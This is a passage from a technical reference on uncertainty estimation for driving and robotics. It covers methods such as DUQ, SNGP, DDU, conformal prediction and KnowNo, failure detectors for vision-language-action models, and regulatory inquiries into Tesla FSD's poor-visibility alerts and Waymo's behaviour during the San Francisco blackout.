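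They trained DUQ on CIFAR-10 and tested whether it could tell those photographs from pictures of house numbers. Its AUROC was 0.927, compared with 0.933 for an ensemble of five networks. Without the penalty, DUQ's AUROC was 0.861, worse than the 0.906 of an ordinary softmax network, so the class centres alone did not help. The penalty reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. It also made training DUQ take about as long as training five ordinary networks (103 seconds per pass through the data, against 105), but in use DUQ took only 25% longer than one ordinary network.

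DUQ was harder to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that a bigger version of DUQ failed to reach reasonable accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and attributes this to the penalty in DUQ's training. Training succeeded after the researchers replaced the penalty with spectral normalization, which SNGP also uses.

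### SNGP: a Gaussian-process output layer

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced the *spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process* (SNGP) in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. The method limits how much the network can stretch distances between inputs, and its output layer responds to distance from the training data.

The method works on residual networks, whose blocks each add a correction g(x) to their input x. If the correction multiplies distances between inputs by at most α, where α < 1, the whole block multiplies them by between 1 − α and 1 + α. Over ten blocks with α = 0.1, the limits are 0.35 and 2.6. With α = 0.5 they are 0.001 and 58, which would allow distances to collapse almost completely, so the guarantee is useful only if α is small. *Spectral normalization* enforces the limit on the correction. After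 each training step, the program estimates the most that each weight matrix can stretch any input. If a matrix can stretch an input by a factor of 1.8 and the limit is 0.9, the program halves all its weights.

The output layer approximates a Gaussian process in which the similarity of two images is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between their features. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. The variance of each class score is small for an image close to many training images and grows with distance from them. To avoid comparing each new image with every training image, as an exact calculation would, SNGP passes the features through 1,024 fixed random functions and fits a Laplace approximation to the weights on their outputs. It then averages the softmax probabilities over the likely scores. A high variance pulls the probabilities closer together, much as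 a high temperature does, but the size of the effect differs from image to image.

The table gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The detection column shows how well their uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 photographs from CIFAR-100 ones, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | Detection | Milliseconds per image |
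|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 96.0% | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.835 | 3.9 |
| DUQ | 94.7% | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.854 | 8.7 |
| Spectral normalization only | 96.0% | 0.025 | 0.178 | 0.859 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 95.9% | 0.029 | 0.175 | 0.887 | 5.6 |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.905 | 6.3 |
| Ensemble of ten | 96.6% | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.888 | 38.1 |

Each of SNGP's two components, used alone, gave slightly worse calibration on corrupted images than an ordinary network. Together they nearly matched the ensemble in about a sixth of the time. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, SNGP's calibration error was 0.117, against 0.138 for the ensemble.

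### DDU: the density of features

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) asked whether the special output layers were necessary. Their method, DDU, keeps the softmax layer and trains a residual network with spectral normalization. After training, it runs the training images through the network once more and fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. For a new image, low density under these Gaussians indicates epistemic uncertainty, and high softmax entropy indicates aleatoric uncertainty.

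Suppose one feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 among lorries. If an overturned lorry has a value of 4, the density there is about 65 million times lower than at the mean. If feature collapse moves the value to 10, the overturned lorry looks typical.

Measuring feature density and softmax entropy separately helps with images that are familiar but ambiguous. In DUQ, a digit that could be a 3 or an 8 may lie between two centres and far from both, so it looks unfamiliar. A DDU experiment tested this with a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, from which a program chose images for labelling, five at a time. When it chose by feature density, the network reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images. When it chose by softmax entropy, accuracy peaked at about 50%, because the program used its limited labels on ambiguous digits.

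However, the density can't replace softmax, because the Gaussians that best fit the features do not generally give well-calibrated class probabilities. The table shows the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.977 | 0.921 |

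SNGP did no better than ordinary softmax on house numbers in this comparison, although it did much better in its developers' own tests. Mukhoti and colleagues measured its uncertainty by entropy instead of the score its developers recommended, which may explain part of the difference.

A harder test used ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs of unfamiliar objects that tend to fool ImageNet classifiers. DDU's AUROC was 0.594 with one residual network and 0.632 with a wider one. Ensembles of three networks did worse, reaching at most 0.555 and 0.580, but DDU's scores were still too low for it to detect unfamiliar objects reliably. With an older network that lacked residual connections, DDU's AUROC was 0.517, close to guessing.

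*Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) combined feature density with an evidential classifier. The method multiplies the class scores by a normalized density and takes exponentials to get the Dirichlet parameters. Where the density is zero, every parameter is exp(0) = 1, so the Dirichlet distribution is flat. The network therefore reports little evidence far from the training data, but only if the features have not collapsed.

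### Adding uncertainty to a finished network

Valdenegro-Toro notes that DUQ and DDU both require changes to the model. *Last-layer Laplace* can instead be added to an already trained network. It keeps the features fixed and fits the Laplace approximation's Gaussian to only the last layer's weights. With 512 features and ten classes, this layer has 5,120 weights, so the table of curvatures has a manageable 26 million entries.

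This reduces the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the training data. In the earlier two-class example, the gap between the scores grew by 0.5 per unit of distance, giving 99.995% confidence after 20 units. Suppose the Gaussian over the weights gives that gap a standard deviation that grows by 0.25 per unit. After 20 units, the gap has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and the average confidence is about 97%. It stays below 98% at any distance because the mean and standard deviation grow in proportion. That is still far too high for a meaningless input, so the benefit depends on how wide the fitted Gaussian is.

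Like the full Laplace approximation, the method covers only one peak of the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that it also ignores uncertainty about the features. If the network computes the same features for an overturned lorry and an upright one, no last layer can tell them apart. The SNGP table gives some indirect evidence, because it includes a similar design that uses the Gaussian-process layer without spectral normalization. Compared with ordinary softmax, that design improved detection from 0.835 to 0.887 but raised the ECE on corrupted images from 0.153 to 0.175.

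### Good detection, weaker calibration

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, argued that most tests of these methods measured how well they detect unusual images rather than how well their uncertainty predicts the classifier's errors. A detector can recognize foggy images perfectly without indicating whether the classifier still labels them correctly. Suppose light snow changes the features greatly but leaves accuracy at 90%, while glare changes them little but cuts accuracy to 50%. A car that relied on feature distance would treat its network's predictions as less reliable in the snow than in the glare.

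"On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty" compared DUQ, SNGP, DDU and related methods with dropout, ensembles and ordinary softmax, and tested whether uncertainty followed accuracy as conditions gradually got worse. The tests used corrupted photographs, corrupted street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, and changing conditions in the driving simulator CARLA. The single-run methods scaled to labelling every pixel of a street scene and detected unfamiliar inputs well, but their uncertainty followed accuracy poorly under distribution shift. For some of the methods, the strength of the limits on the features had little connection with how well they detected unfamiliar inputs or how closely their uncertainty followed accuracy.

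The criticism is weaker for SNGP. Postels and colleagues state that its developers had measured calibration only on familiar data, but the table above includes results on corrupted images from the SNGP paper. However, those results are for ECE, which does not measure whether the images the network is most uncertain about are the ones it gets wrong.

Later work mostly made the methods easier to train. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) redesigned DUQ so that the network's structure limits stretching and shrinking, which removes the need for a penalty. This gives firmer control over feature collapse but does not make distance a measure of error. In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg rated SNGP among the strongest single-network methods but repeated the warning that such estimates are sensitive to the architecture and training. They added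 that a single network does not capture the disagreement between separately trained networks.

### Damaged cameras and lidar

Cars usually combine, or *fuse*, features from several sensors before detecting objects. *CRUISE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses feature distance to reduce the influence of a failing sensor. For each sensor, it stores the features of a quarter of the training scenes. In a new scene, it measures how far the features at each location are from the nearest features stored for that location. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, then refines this map of distances. The system weakens the features in uncertain locations before fusing them across sensors.

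The researchers simulated faults in recorded drives from the aiMotive dataset and compared five ways of estimating uncertainty. A posterior network turns feature density into evidence. Two methods add dropout or noise to a finished network. LDU, from 2022, compares features with learned reference points in a single run. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and locating objects.

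| Method | Motion blur | Over-exposure | Under-exposure | Lidar noise | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior network | 60.4 | 63.1 | 60.2 | 64.1 | Not given |
| Added dropout | 62.0 | 64.5 | 63.3 | 64.3 | 0.60 |
| Added noise | 62.6 | 64.9 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 0.62 |
| LDU | 62.1 | 65.1 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 0.55 |
| CRUISE | 66.0 | 65.6 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 0.70 |

CRUISE clearly led under blur and under-exposure. It led by about half a point on the other two faults, but LDU was slightly better on them under a second version of the score. Using distance alone, without the vision-language model, CRUISE averaged 63.6 over the four faults, slightly below LDU and the added-noise method. The comparison did not include SNGP, DDU or full ensembles.

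These times are too long for a car at 20 metres per second, which travels 14 metres in 0.70 seconds and 11 metres in 0.55. The car in the example at the start of this reference had only ten metres to spare before it had to brake, and it would travel further than that before even the fastest of these methods finished. At walking pace, a vehicle would travel only about a metre during the delay. The uncertainty estimate is not the main cause of the delay. CRUISE still took 0.67 seconds without the vision-language model, and comparing features with the stored ones needs less than 5% as much arithmetic as the perception network. Wang and colleagues ran the tests on a single graphics card from 2020, so faster hardware and better software could shorten the delay.

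In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a variance for each part of the camera and lidar data instead of measuring distance. During training, a program damages the data in 13 ways, such as mud on the lens or a blocked wedge of the lidar scan, and records where the damage is. The network learns to predict a higher variance there, about 20 times higher in most of its outputs when the damage is complete. The car then gives those parts less weight before fusion and keeps using the rest of the same sensor's data. The paper reports 34 milliseconds per frame, during which the car travels 0.7 metres. This is fast enough for driving and for a lidar that scans ten times a second.

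The researchers tested it on 36 simulated routes in CARLA, with a driving score out of 100 that combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. With a damaged camera, it scored 42.6 and TransFuser, an established fusion network, scored 32.1. With a damaged lidar, the scores were 44.9 and 36.4, and with both sensors damaged, 38.2 and 24.5. Scores varied by 5 to 7 points across only three runs, so the advantage is clearest when both sensors are damaged.

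Using the estimate before fusion makes sense for a muddy lens, because bad features are hard to remove once they have mixed with good ones. It is riskier for unfamiliar objects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a large feature distance may come from a failing sensor or from a valid scene unlike any in the training data. If the system treats an overturned lorry as a sensor fault, it weakens the features that show the lorry. CRUISE relies on its vision-language model to tell the two cases apart, but the aiMotive test simulated only sensor faults. CRUISE's training loss also pulls features in uncertain regions towards the nearest stored ones, which could encourage feature collapse.

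Tao and colleagues reduce this risk by training the variance on known damage, but their network may not detect other kinds. The network also produces an overall uncertainty for the planned path, which a separate safety controller could use after fusion. This second output matters when a sensor fails completely, because the network can then no longer distinguish reliable parts of the data from unreliable ones. Even for one of the 13 trained faults, a shift in colour, the camera variance rose only 1.1-fold, compared with 37-fold for a total loss of signal. This is probably because the network's features hardly respond to colour shifts. The shifts in the test were mild, and the researchers did not measure their effect on driving separately, but a stronger one could change how a traffic light looks.

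## Guaranteed error rates and robots that ask for help, 2021 to 2026

The single-run methods estimate a car's uncertainty but do not guarantee how often the truth will lie within a stated margin. *Conformal prediction* adds this guarantee by turning any model's outputs, however badly calibrated, into intervals or sets that contain the truth at a chosen average rate, provided that new data resemble the calibration data.

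### From 99 past errors to a margin

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory of conformal prediction in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The original procedure refits the model for every candidate answer, which is impractical for a large neural network. The *split* version, which Vovk and others published in 2002, trains the network once and sets aside some labelled examples. Few people in deep learning used it until about 2021, when Angelopoulos and Bates published a tutorial, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The method probably also spread because it needs only a few lines of code and no change to the network.

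Suppose an engineer has 99 images that the network did not train on, each with a measured distance. The engineer sorts the network's 99 errors by size and, for a 90% target, takes the 90th smallest. If that is 2.4 metres, the car reports every distance as the estimate plus or minus 2.4 metres. An object estimated at 50 metres should then lie between 47.6 and 52.4 metres. In general, with n past errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

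k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

The proof is by counting. If the next image is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to hold any place when all 100 errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than 2.4 metres. This holds even if the errors aren't Gaussian or the network is inaccurate, though an inaccurate network gets a wide margin.

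The argument requires the 100 errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent examples from the same conditions satisfy this, but 99 successive frames of one parked lorry followed by a frame of a cyclist at dusk do not.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 99 errors, the true coverage of a particular margin will usually fall between about 85% and 94%. More calibration examples narrow that range, and small miss rates require more examples anyway. To promise a miss rate of 0.1%, the threshold for stopping in the earlier braking example, an engineer needs at least 999 past errors. With exactly 999, the margin is the largest error among them, so one bad image can set the margin for the whole fleet.

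### Right on average and wrong at night

Suppose a car does four fifths of its driving by day, when its intervals contain the true distance 95% of the time, and one fifth at night, when they contain it only 70% of the time. The average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the guarantee holds. At night, though, the intervals miss the true distance 30% of the time, three times the 10% its engineers intended. A fixed margin makes this imbalance likely, because 2.4 metres may be too wide for a sharp image and too narrow for a dark one.

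One remedy is to calibrate day and night separately, which restores 90% in each but requires enough labelled examples from both. Another is to divide every past error by the network's predicted standard deviation before sorting. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.5, an image with a predicted standard deviation of 1 metre gets a margin of 1.5 metres, and one with a predicted standard deviation of 4 metres gets a margin of 6 metres. Gillis and Trappenberg date a related method, conformalized quantile regression, to 2019. It starts with a network that predicts the two ends of an interval, then moves both ends by one calibrated amount.

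Conformal prediction can use the uncertainty estimates from earlier sections to scale the errors, which corrects for estimates that are all wrong by the same factor. If an evidential network's standard deviations are all 100 times too large, the ratios of error to standard deviation are 100 times too small, and the margins come out the same. Scaling doesn't correct estimates that rank inputs wrongly. If a network's predicted spread stays flat after dark, its margins will still miss too often at night, and the average miss rate across day and night still won't show it.

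In *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (2019), Barber and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input. A carmaker can guarantee 90% coverage separately for day and night driving, but not for overturned lorries if it has no past errors on them.

### When the road changes

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, gave up exchangeability and let the margin respond to its own mistakes. Their method keeps a working miss rate, α(t), and updates it after each prediction:

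α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ × (α − miss(t))

Here α is the target, γ is a step size, and miss(t) is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one interval in ten misses.

The long-run miss rate approaches the target. With these settings and a starting rate of 0.1, the actual miss rate after 10,000 predictions is within 0.9 percentage points of 10%. This guarantee holds in snow, in a new country, and when the car's own behaviour affects what it encounters, because the proof requires no assumptions about where the data come from.

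At ten predictions a second, 10,000 predictions take about 17 minutes. After the first 100 seconds the bound is still 9 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. Suppose the car enters a fog bank and every interval starts to miss. After about a dozen misses in a row, the working rate drops below zero and the interval becomes infinitely wide, so it gives no information about the distance. By then a car moving at 20 metres per second has travelled about 24 metres using wrong distance estimates. Misses tend to cluster at the start of a change, when they matter most, and later periods with few misses bring the average back down.

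The method also needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. A car can check an estimated distance against its lidar or again as it gets closer, but it gets no correction for a pedestrian it never detected.

### Planning around people who move

A car needs a margin around each future position of a moving pedestrian. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments Using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) built a planner that calculates these margins. It predicts where each person will be at each of the next several moments, and compares past predictions with recorded paths to get a conformal radius for each moment. It then plans a route that stays outside the circles with these radii around the predicted positions. They demonstrated the planner at a pedestrian-filled junction in the CARLA simulator.

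The car is safe only if every circle contains the pedestrian's actual position. Suppose the plan looks 20 steps ahead and the engineer wants 95% confidence in all 20 circles. The simplest approach divides the permitted 5% error equally, so each circle may miss the pedestrian only 0.25% of the time. This requires at least 399 recorded paths and produces large circles, which may leave the car nowhere to go on a busy pavement.

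More fundamentally, the guarantee assumes that pedestrians' behaviour doesn't depend on the car's. If the recordings come from streets where cars rarely yield, and the new car brakes early for everyone, people will learn to step out in front of it. The recorded paths then no longer resemble the new ones. Using new recordings changes the circles and therefore the car's driving, which changes the pedestrians' behaviour again. In 2023, Dixit and colleagues combined conformal planning with the adaptive update, so the recorded and new paths no longer need to match. But the guarantee then holds only on average over time, and safety depends on it holding at the moment somebody steps off the kerb.

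### KnowNo and the two bowls

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) described KnowNo, a system from Princeton University and Google DeepMind that lets robots that plan with a large language model stop and ask for help. In the paper's example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

The language model first generates four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The program then prompts the model to choose a letter, and each letter's probability becomes that option's score. Scoring letters avoids the problem that a whole sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

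To calibrate, people label the right option in 400 past scenarios, which takes about an hour and a half for tasks with one step. The conformal procedure then finds a threshold that the right option's score nearly always reaches. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the scores are 0.90 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

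Ren and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the specific calibration set they had, rather than an average over many possible sets, so they calibrated for higher coverage than their target. Under their formula, to be 99% confident of at least 85% coverage with 400 calibration examples, one must calibrate for about 89%.

In tasks with several steps, the robot's own actions affect what it sees next, which the motion planner's guarantee assumed would not happen. KnowNo handles this by calibrating on whole sequences in which every earlier step was correct. Each sequence gets the lowest score of any of its correct steps, so if those steps score 0.8, 0.35 and 0.6, the sequence scores 0.35. One threshold then covers all the steps. As long as the right option stays in the set and the person picks it, the robot remains on the path that the calibration data describe, and the proof holds. This works only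 because a person corrects the robot each time it is unsure, which a pedestrian doesn't do for a car.

In the main hardware test, a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the language model knew. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of probability until their total passes a fixed level. The figures in the table come from real trials, 50 for each of the two methods that ask for help.

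| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a request for help | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 38% | 0% | 0% |

The target was 75%, and KnowNo came as close to it as 50 trials can show. But it asked for help in nearly every trial. The researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, and a household robot would presumably get clearer ones. Still, guaranteeing a success rate doesn't limit how often a robot asks for help, and a robot could meet any target by asking every time. In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo asked for help 14 percentage points less often than Simple Set.

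With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E whatever they were, 87% of plans were still correct, above the 85% target, but the rate of requests for help rose to 86%. Conformal prediction generally maintains the error rate with a weak model by shifting the burden elsewhere, here to the people who spend time answering the requests. An alternative that ran the language model with 20 different prompts and counted its answers could also do well, but it took 20 times as long, and in some scenarios all 20 runs missed the right option.

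Asking for help suits a robot that can stand still at a counter, but a car that asks a remote person to confirm what it sees, as Waymo's cars sometimes do, is in traffic while it waits for an answer.

The guarantee of task success also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the person answers truthfully. If the camera software has labelled the metal bowl as plastic, KnowNo may choose the wrong step with high confidence, and calibration on correctly labelled scenes will not reveal the error.

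### Checking a robot's memory from several angles

UQ-DAAAM, which MIT announced in November 2026, deals with mistaken labels in a robot's memory. Zewe (2026), in *Clearing up a robot's fuzzy memory*, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch a defibrillator that it has labeled as a fire extinguisher. The robot builds a map as it moves, and a vision-language model describes each object for later use. Earlier systems stored these descriptions as if they were all correct.

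Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone (2026), in *Remember with Confidence*, have the model describe each object from three views and measure how far the descriptions disagree. A text encoder turns each description into a vector of length 1, so that similar meanings point in similar directions. The program lengthens the vectors of descriptions that the model produced with low probability, puts them all in a matrix Z, and calculates

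u = log det(ZᵀZ + λI)

where λ is a tiny constant. The determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span. For two confident descriptions with similarity c, it is about 1 − c². A similarity of 0.9 gives u = −1.7 and a similarity of 0.5 gives u = −0.3, so more disagreement means a higher score.

If the score is above a threshold, the system gets up to two more views in which the object is large and central. A language model then merges the descriptions, giving priority to the later ones. In one case, the robot had stored a dark shape on a roof as a squirrel and corrected this to a chimney after further views.

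The researchers tested the system on recordings from an outdoor robot, some of them over half an hour long, by asking questions about what the robot had seen. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 76.1%. Giving badly seen objects the same number of extra views without using an uncertainty score raised accuracy to 73.8%, so the score accounts for a little under half of the gain. The average error in locating objects fell from 41.8 to 37.8 metres, but on the longest recordings it rose from 53.5 to 58.9 metres.

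UQ-DAAAM resolved the uncertainty of 92.3% of the flagged objects, compared with 34.2% when it chose objects by view quality and 5.6% when it chose at random. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the two alternatives used many of their extra views on objects that were not flagged and so had little chance of resolving the flagged ones. The uncertainty score, u, also tends to fall when descriptions are added, regardless of their content. For example, if two confident descriptions have a similarity of 0.5 and a third has the same similarity to both, u drops from −0.3 to −0.7, although the third disagrees with the first two as much as they disagree with each other.

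The "probabilistic guarantees" in the paper's subtitle differ in kind from KnowNo's. The theorem proves that a better view is at least as likely as a worse one to lower the score, but it assumes without proof that better views tend to produce descriptions that fit the existing ones. It doesn't bound the share of wrong descriptions in memory. Agreement between descriptions can't provide that bound on its own, since three views of a defibrillator in a red box might all produce "fire extinguisher".

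On three sets of questions about images, the score predicted wrong answers about as well as an existing measure called EigenScore, with AUROCs of 0.853, 0.746 and 0.763 against EigenScore's 0.850, 0.741 and 0.766. The new score was much better calibrated. Zhang and colleagues also state that it was the best for deciding which questions to decline, but their results show that EigenScore did better on all three sets.

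The system runs at 13.5 frames per second on one graphics card, faster than the recordings' ten frames per second, so a robot could use it while moving. Andrew Corselli's *Tech Briefs* article *How Do You Teach a Robot It Might Be Wrong?* (2026) quotes Gorlo, who expects robot perception to rely more on prediction. People similarly predict what they will observe and are surprised when the two don't match. The adaptive update of Gibbs and Candès already uses a much simpler form of this mismatch between prediction and observation.

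### Which signal warns of failure?

Unlike KnowNo's planner, a *vision-language-action model* directly produces the robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. Many of these models choose each movement from a list of discrete tokens, each with a probability, as a language model chooses words. They generally can't answer questions about their own confidence, so the token probabilities are the closest substitute.

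Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, averaged those probabilities and compared them with how often simulated robot arms completed their tasks. Calibration was best about halfway through a task. It was worse at the start, because the robot had seen too little, and towards the end. The probabilities describe the next action and only indirectly the outcome, so a robot that had already failed beyond recovery could still be confident about its next movement.

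Two simple corrections reduced calibration error. The first averages the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, while the robot still acts on the original wording. It cut the calibration error of one model, OpenVLA, by up to about 40%. The second rescales the confidence of each kind of movement separately, because some kinds had up to twice the calibration error of others, and the worst kinds varied between models and tasks. It reduced calibration error by almost 20% in some cases. All the tests took place in simulation, on tasks like those the models had trained on.

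*SAFE* (2025) compares the signals most directly. Its developers recorded robot arms succeeding and failing, then tested how well each signal separated the failures from the successes on tasks that the detectors had not seen. Their own detector, also called SAFE, is a small network that computes a failure score from the model's internal features, the same kind of numbers that DDU compares. The table shows the AUROC in simulation for three models, one of which, π0, was tested in two environments.

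| Signal | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0 | π0, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability (best version) | 0.538 | 0.694 | None | None |
| Spread of gripper commands over ten samples | 0.645 | 0.744 | 0.752 | 0.693 |
| Agreement between successive plans, ten samples | None | 0.853 | 0.479 | 0.622 |
| Distance between features | 0.695 | 0.846 | 0.703 | 0.713 |
| SAFE (simpler version) | 0.735 | 0.804 | 0.733 | 0.848 |

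Internal features worked best on average, and token probability worst. But agreement across samples did narrowly better than the other methods in two of the four comparisons, using a different version each time. The version that did best for π0-FAST was slightly worse than guessing for π0. Drawing ten samples also made the models 1.5 to 2.2 times slower, whereas SAFE added less than a millisecond. In tests on a real robot arm, SAFE again performed best, with feature distance close behind.

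The poor result for token probability seems to conflict with Zollo and Zemel, who found the same signal informative and in several settings fairly well calibrated. Part of the explanation is probably that good calibration doesn't imply good ranking. Zollo and Zemel found that some of their low calibration errors, but not all, could be explained by average confidence matching the average success rate. SAFE also used the highest score from the whole run, including the late stage, where Zollo and Zemel found confidence least reliable.

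How a detector combines its uncertainty readings over time can matter as much as the signal it uses. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) warns that an average over a long task can hide a brief rise in uncertainty. For example, if uncertainty is 2 for five steps during a grasp and 0.1 for the other 195 steps of the task, the average is about 0.15, the same as if it had been 0.15 at every step.

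SAFE sets its alarm threshold by applying conformal prediction to successful runs. An engineer can therefore cap the share of successful runs that set off a false alarm, for example at 10%. The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. It is also doubtful for new tasks, which the detector is meant to handle, because the developers calibrated the threshold on familiar tasks, and this breaks exchangeability.

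None of these comparisons involved a driving model, and the ranking of signals might not carry over to one. The feature-based detectors learned from failed runs as well as successful ones, including 30 failures for each of 13 tasks on the real arm. A carmaker can't collect crashes the way a laboratory collects failed runs, so it would have to rely on simulated crashes or on moments when a safety driver took over. Measuring agreement across samples doesn't require failure data, so it may be worth the extra computing time on the road. The nearest evidence from driving is still the simulator study by Michelmore and colleagues, in which disagreement between dropout runs rose up to five seconds before a crash.

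A warning also has to come early enough to act on. *LM-X* (2026) describes a model that predicts a variance for its own actions and raises an alarm when that variance rises suddenly, rather than when it is high. Across seven tasks with real robots, with the alarm set to sound falsely in 10% of successful runs, the average warning came 1.54 seconds before the failure, or 0.93 seconds without broad pretraining. A warning of 1.54 seconds may be enough for an arm to let go of a part it is forcing into place, but a car at 20 metres per second covers 31 metres in that time and needs about 40 metres to stop.

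## From warning to safe action on the road, 2022 to 2026

A car needs warnings early enough to act on and a safe way to respond to them. In recent cases on American roads, Teslas kept driving through glare, fog and dust and warned their drivers late or not at all. During a blackout, Waymo's driverless taxis requested help so often that they blocked the streets.

### Warnings that came too late

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it at all times. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. In October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether FSD could detect such conditions and respond to them.

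By March 2026 the inquiry covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes investigators had reviewed, the software failed to recognise common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

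Better-calibrated confidence scores would not have helped with vehicles that the detector missed. A separate visibility check can still work in those cases because it evaluates the image rather than the objects in it. Tesla had therefore chosen a sensible kind of safeguard, but it often failed to detect the poor visibility it was designed to catch.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the visibility software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also suspected that the count of crashes was too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for them.

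In a second document with the same title, NHTSA refers to Tesla's public statement in April 2025 that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Even if the technique does so, it would presumably help less in thick fog or dust, where much of the light from the car ahead never reaches the camera.

The regulator upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis in March 2026. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* describes this as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall.

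### The threshold behind an alert

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for the confidence value at which each alert appears. It also asked how long the software takes to recognise fog or glare that has come into view, how long the alert takes to follow, and how much time then remains before FSD disengages. For two versions of the software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, Tesla has to supply the size of the training data, the cutoff, and the numbers of correct alerts, false alerts and misses. These requests suggest that both versions are trained classifiers, but they are weak evidence of how the software works.

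The letter also covers a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla must explain the change and supply any tests of its effect on drivers. It must also describe every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and any resulting increase in missed detections.

These two requests belong together, because a cutoff that prevents false alerts usually causes misses. Suppose glare blinds the cameras in 10 of 1,000 drives. With a low cutoff, the software gives an alert in 9 of those 10 drives and in 99 of the other 990. Only 8% of its alerts are then real, and drivers will soon ignore them. With a high cutoff, it gives an alert in 6 of the 10 and in 10 of the others, so 38% of its alerts are real, but it gives no warning in four drives where the cameras are blinded. Drivers complain about false alerts but rarely about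 missing ones, because they don't know an alert should have appeared, so a company that goes by complaints will tend to set the cutoff too high.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them, including those on alerts and false braking, to 23 September. No public outcome seems to have followed by early December. The answers may also stay secret. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire earlier response, so no public version of it exists.

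### Taxis that stopped to ask

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles cross in turn, but a car may first send staff a request to confirm its decision. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The blackout also caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion.

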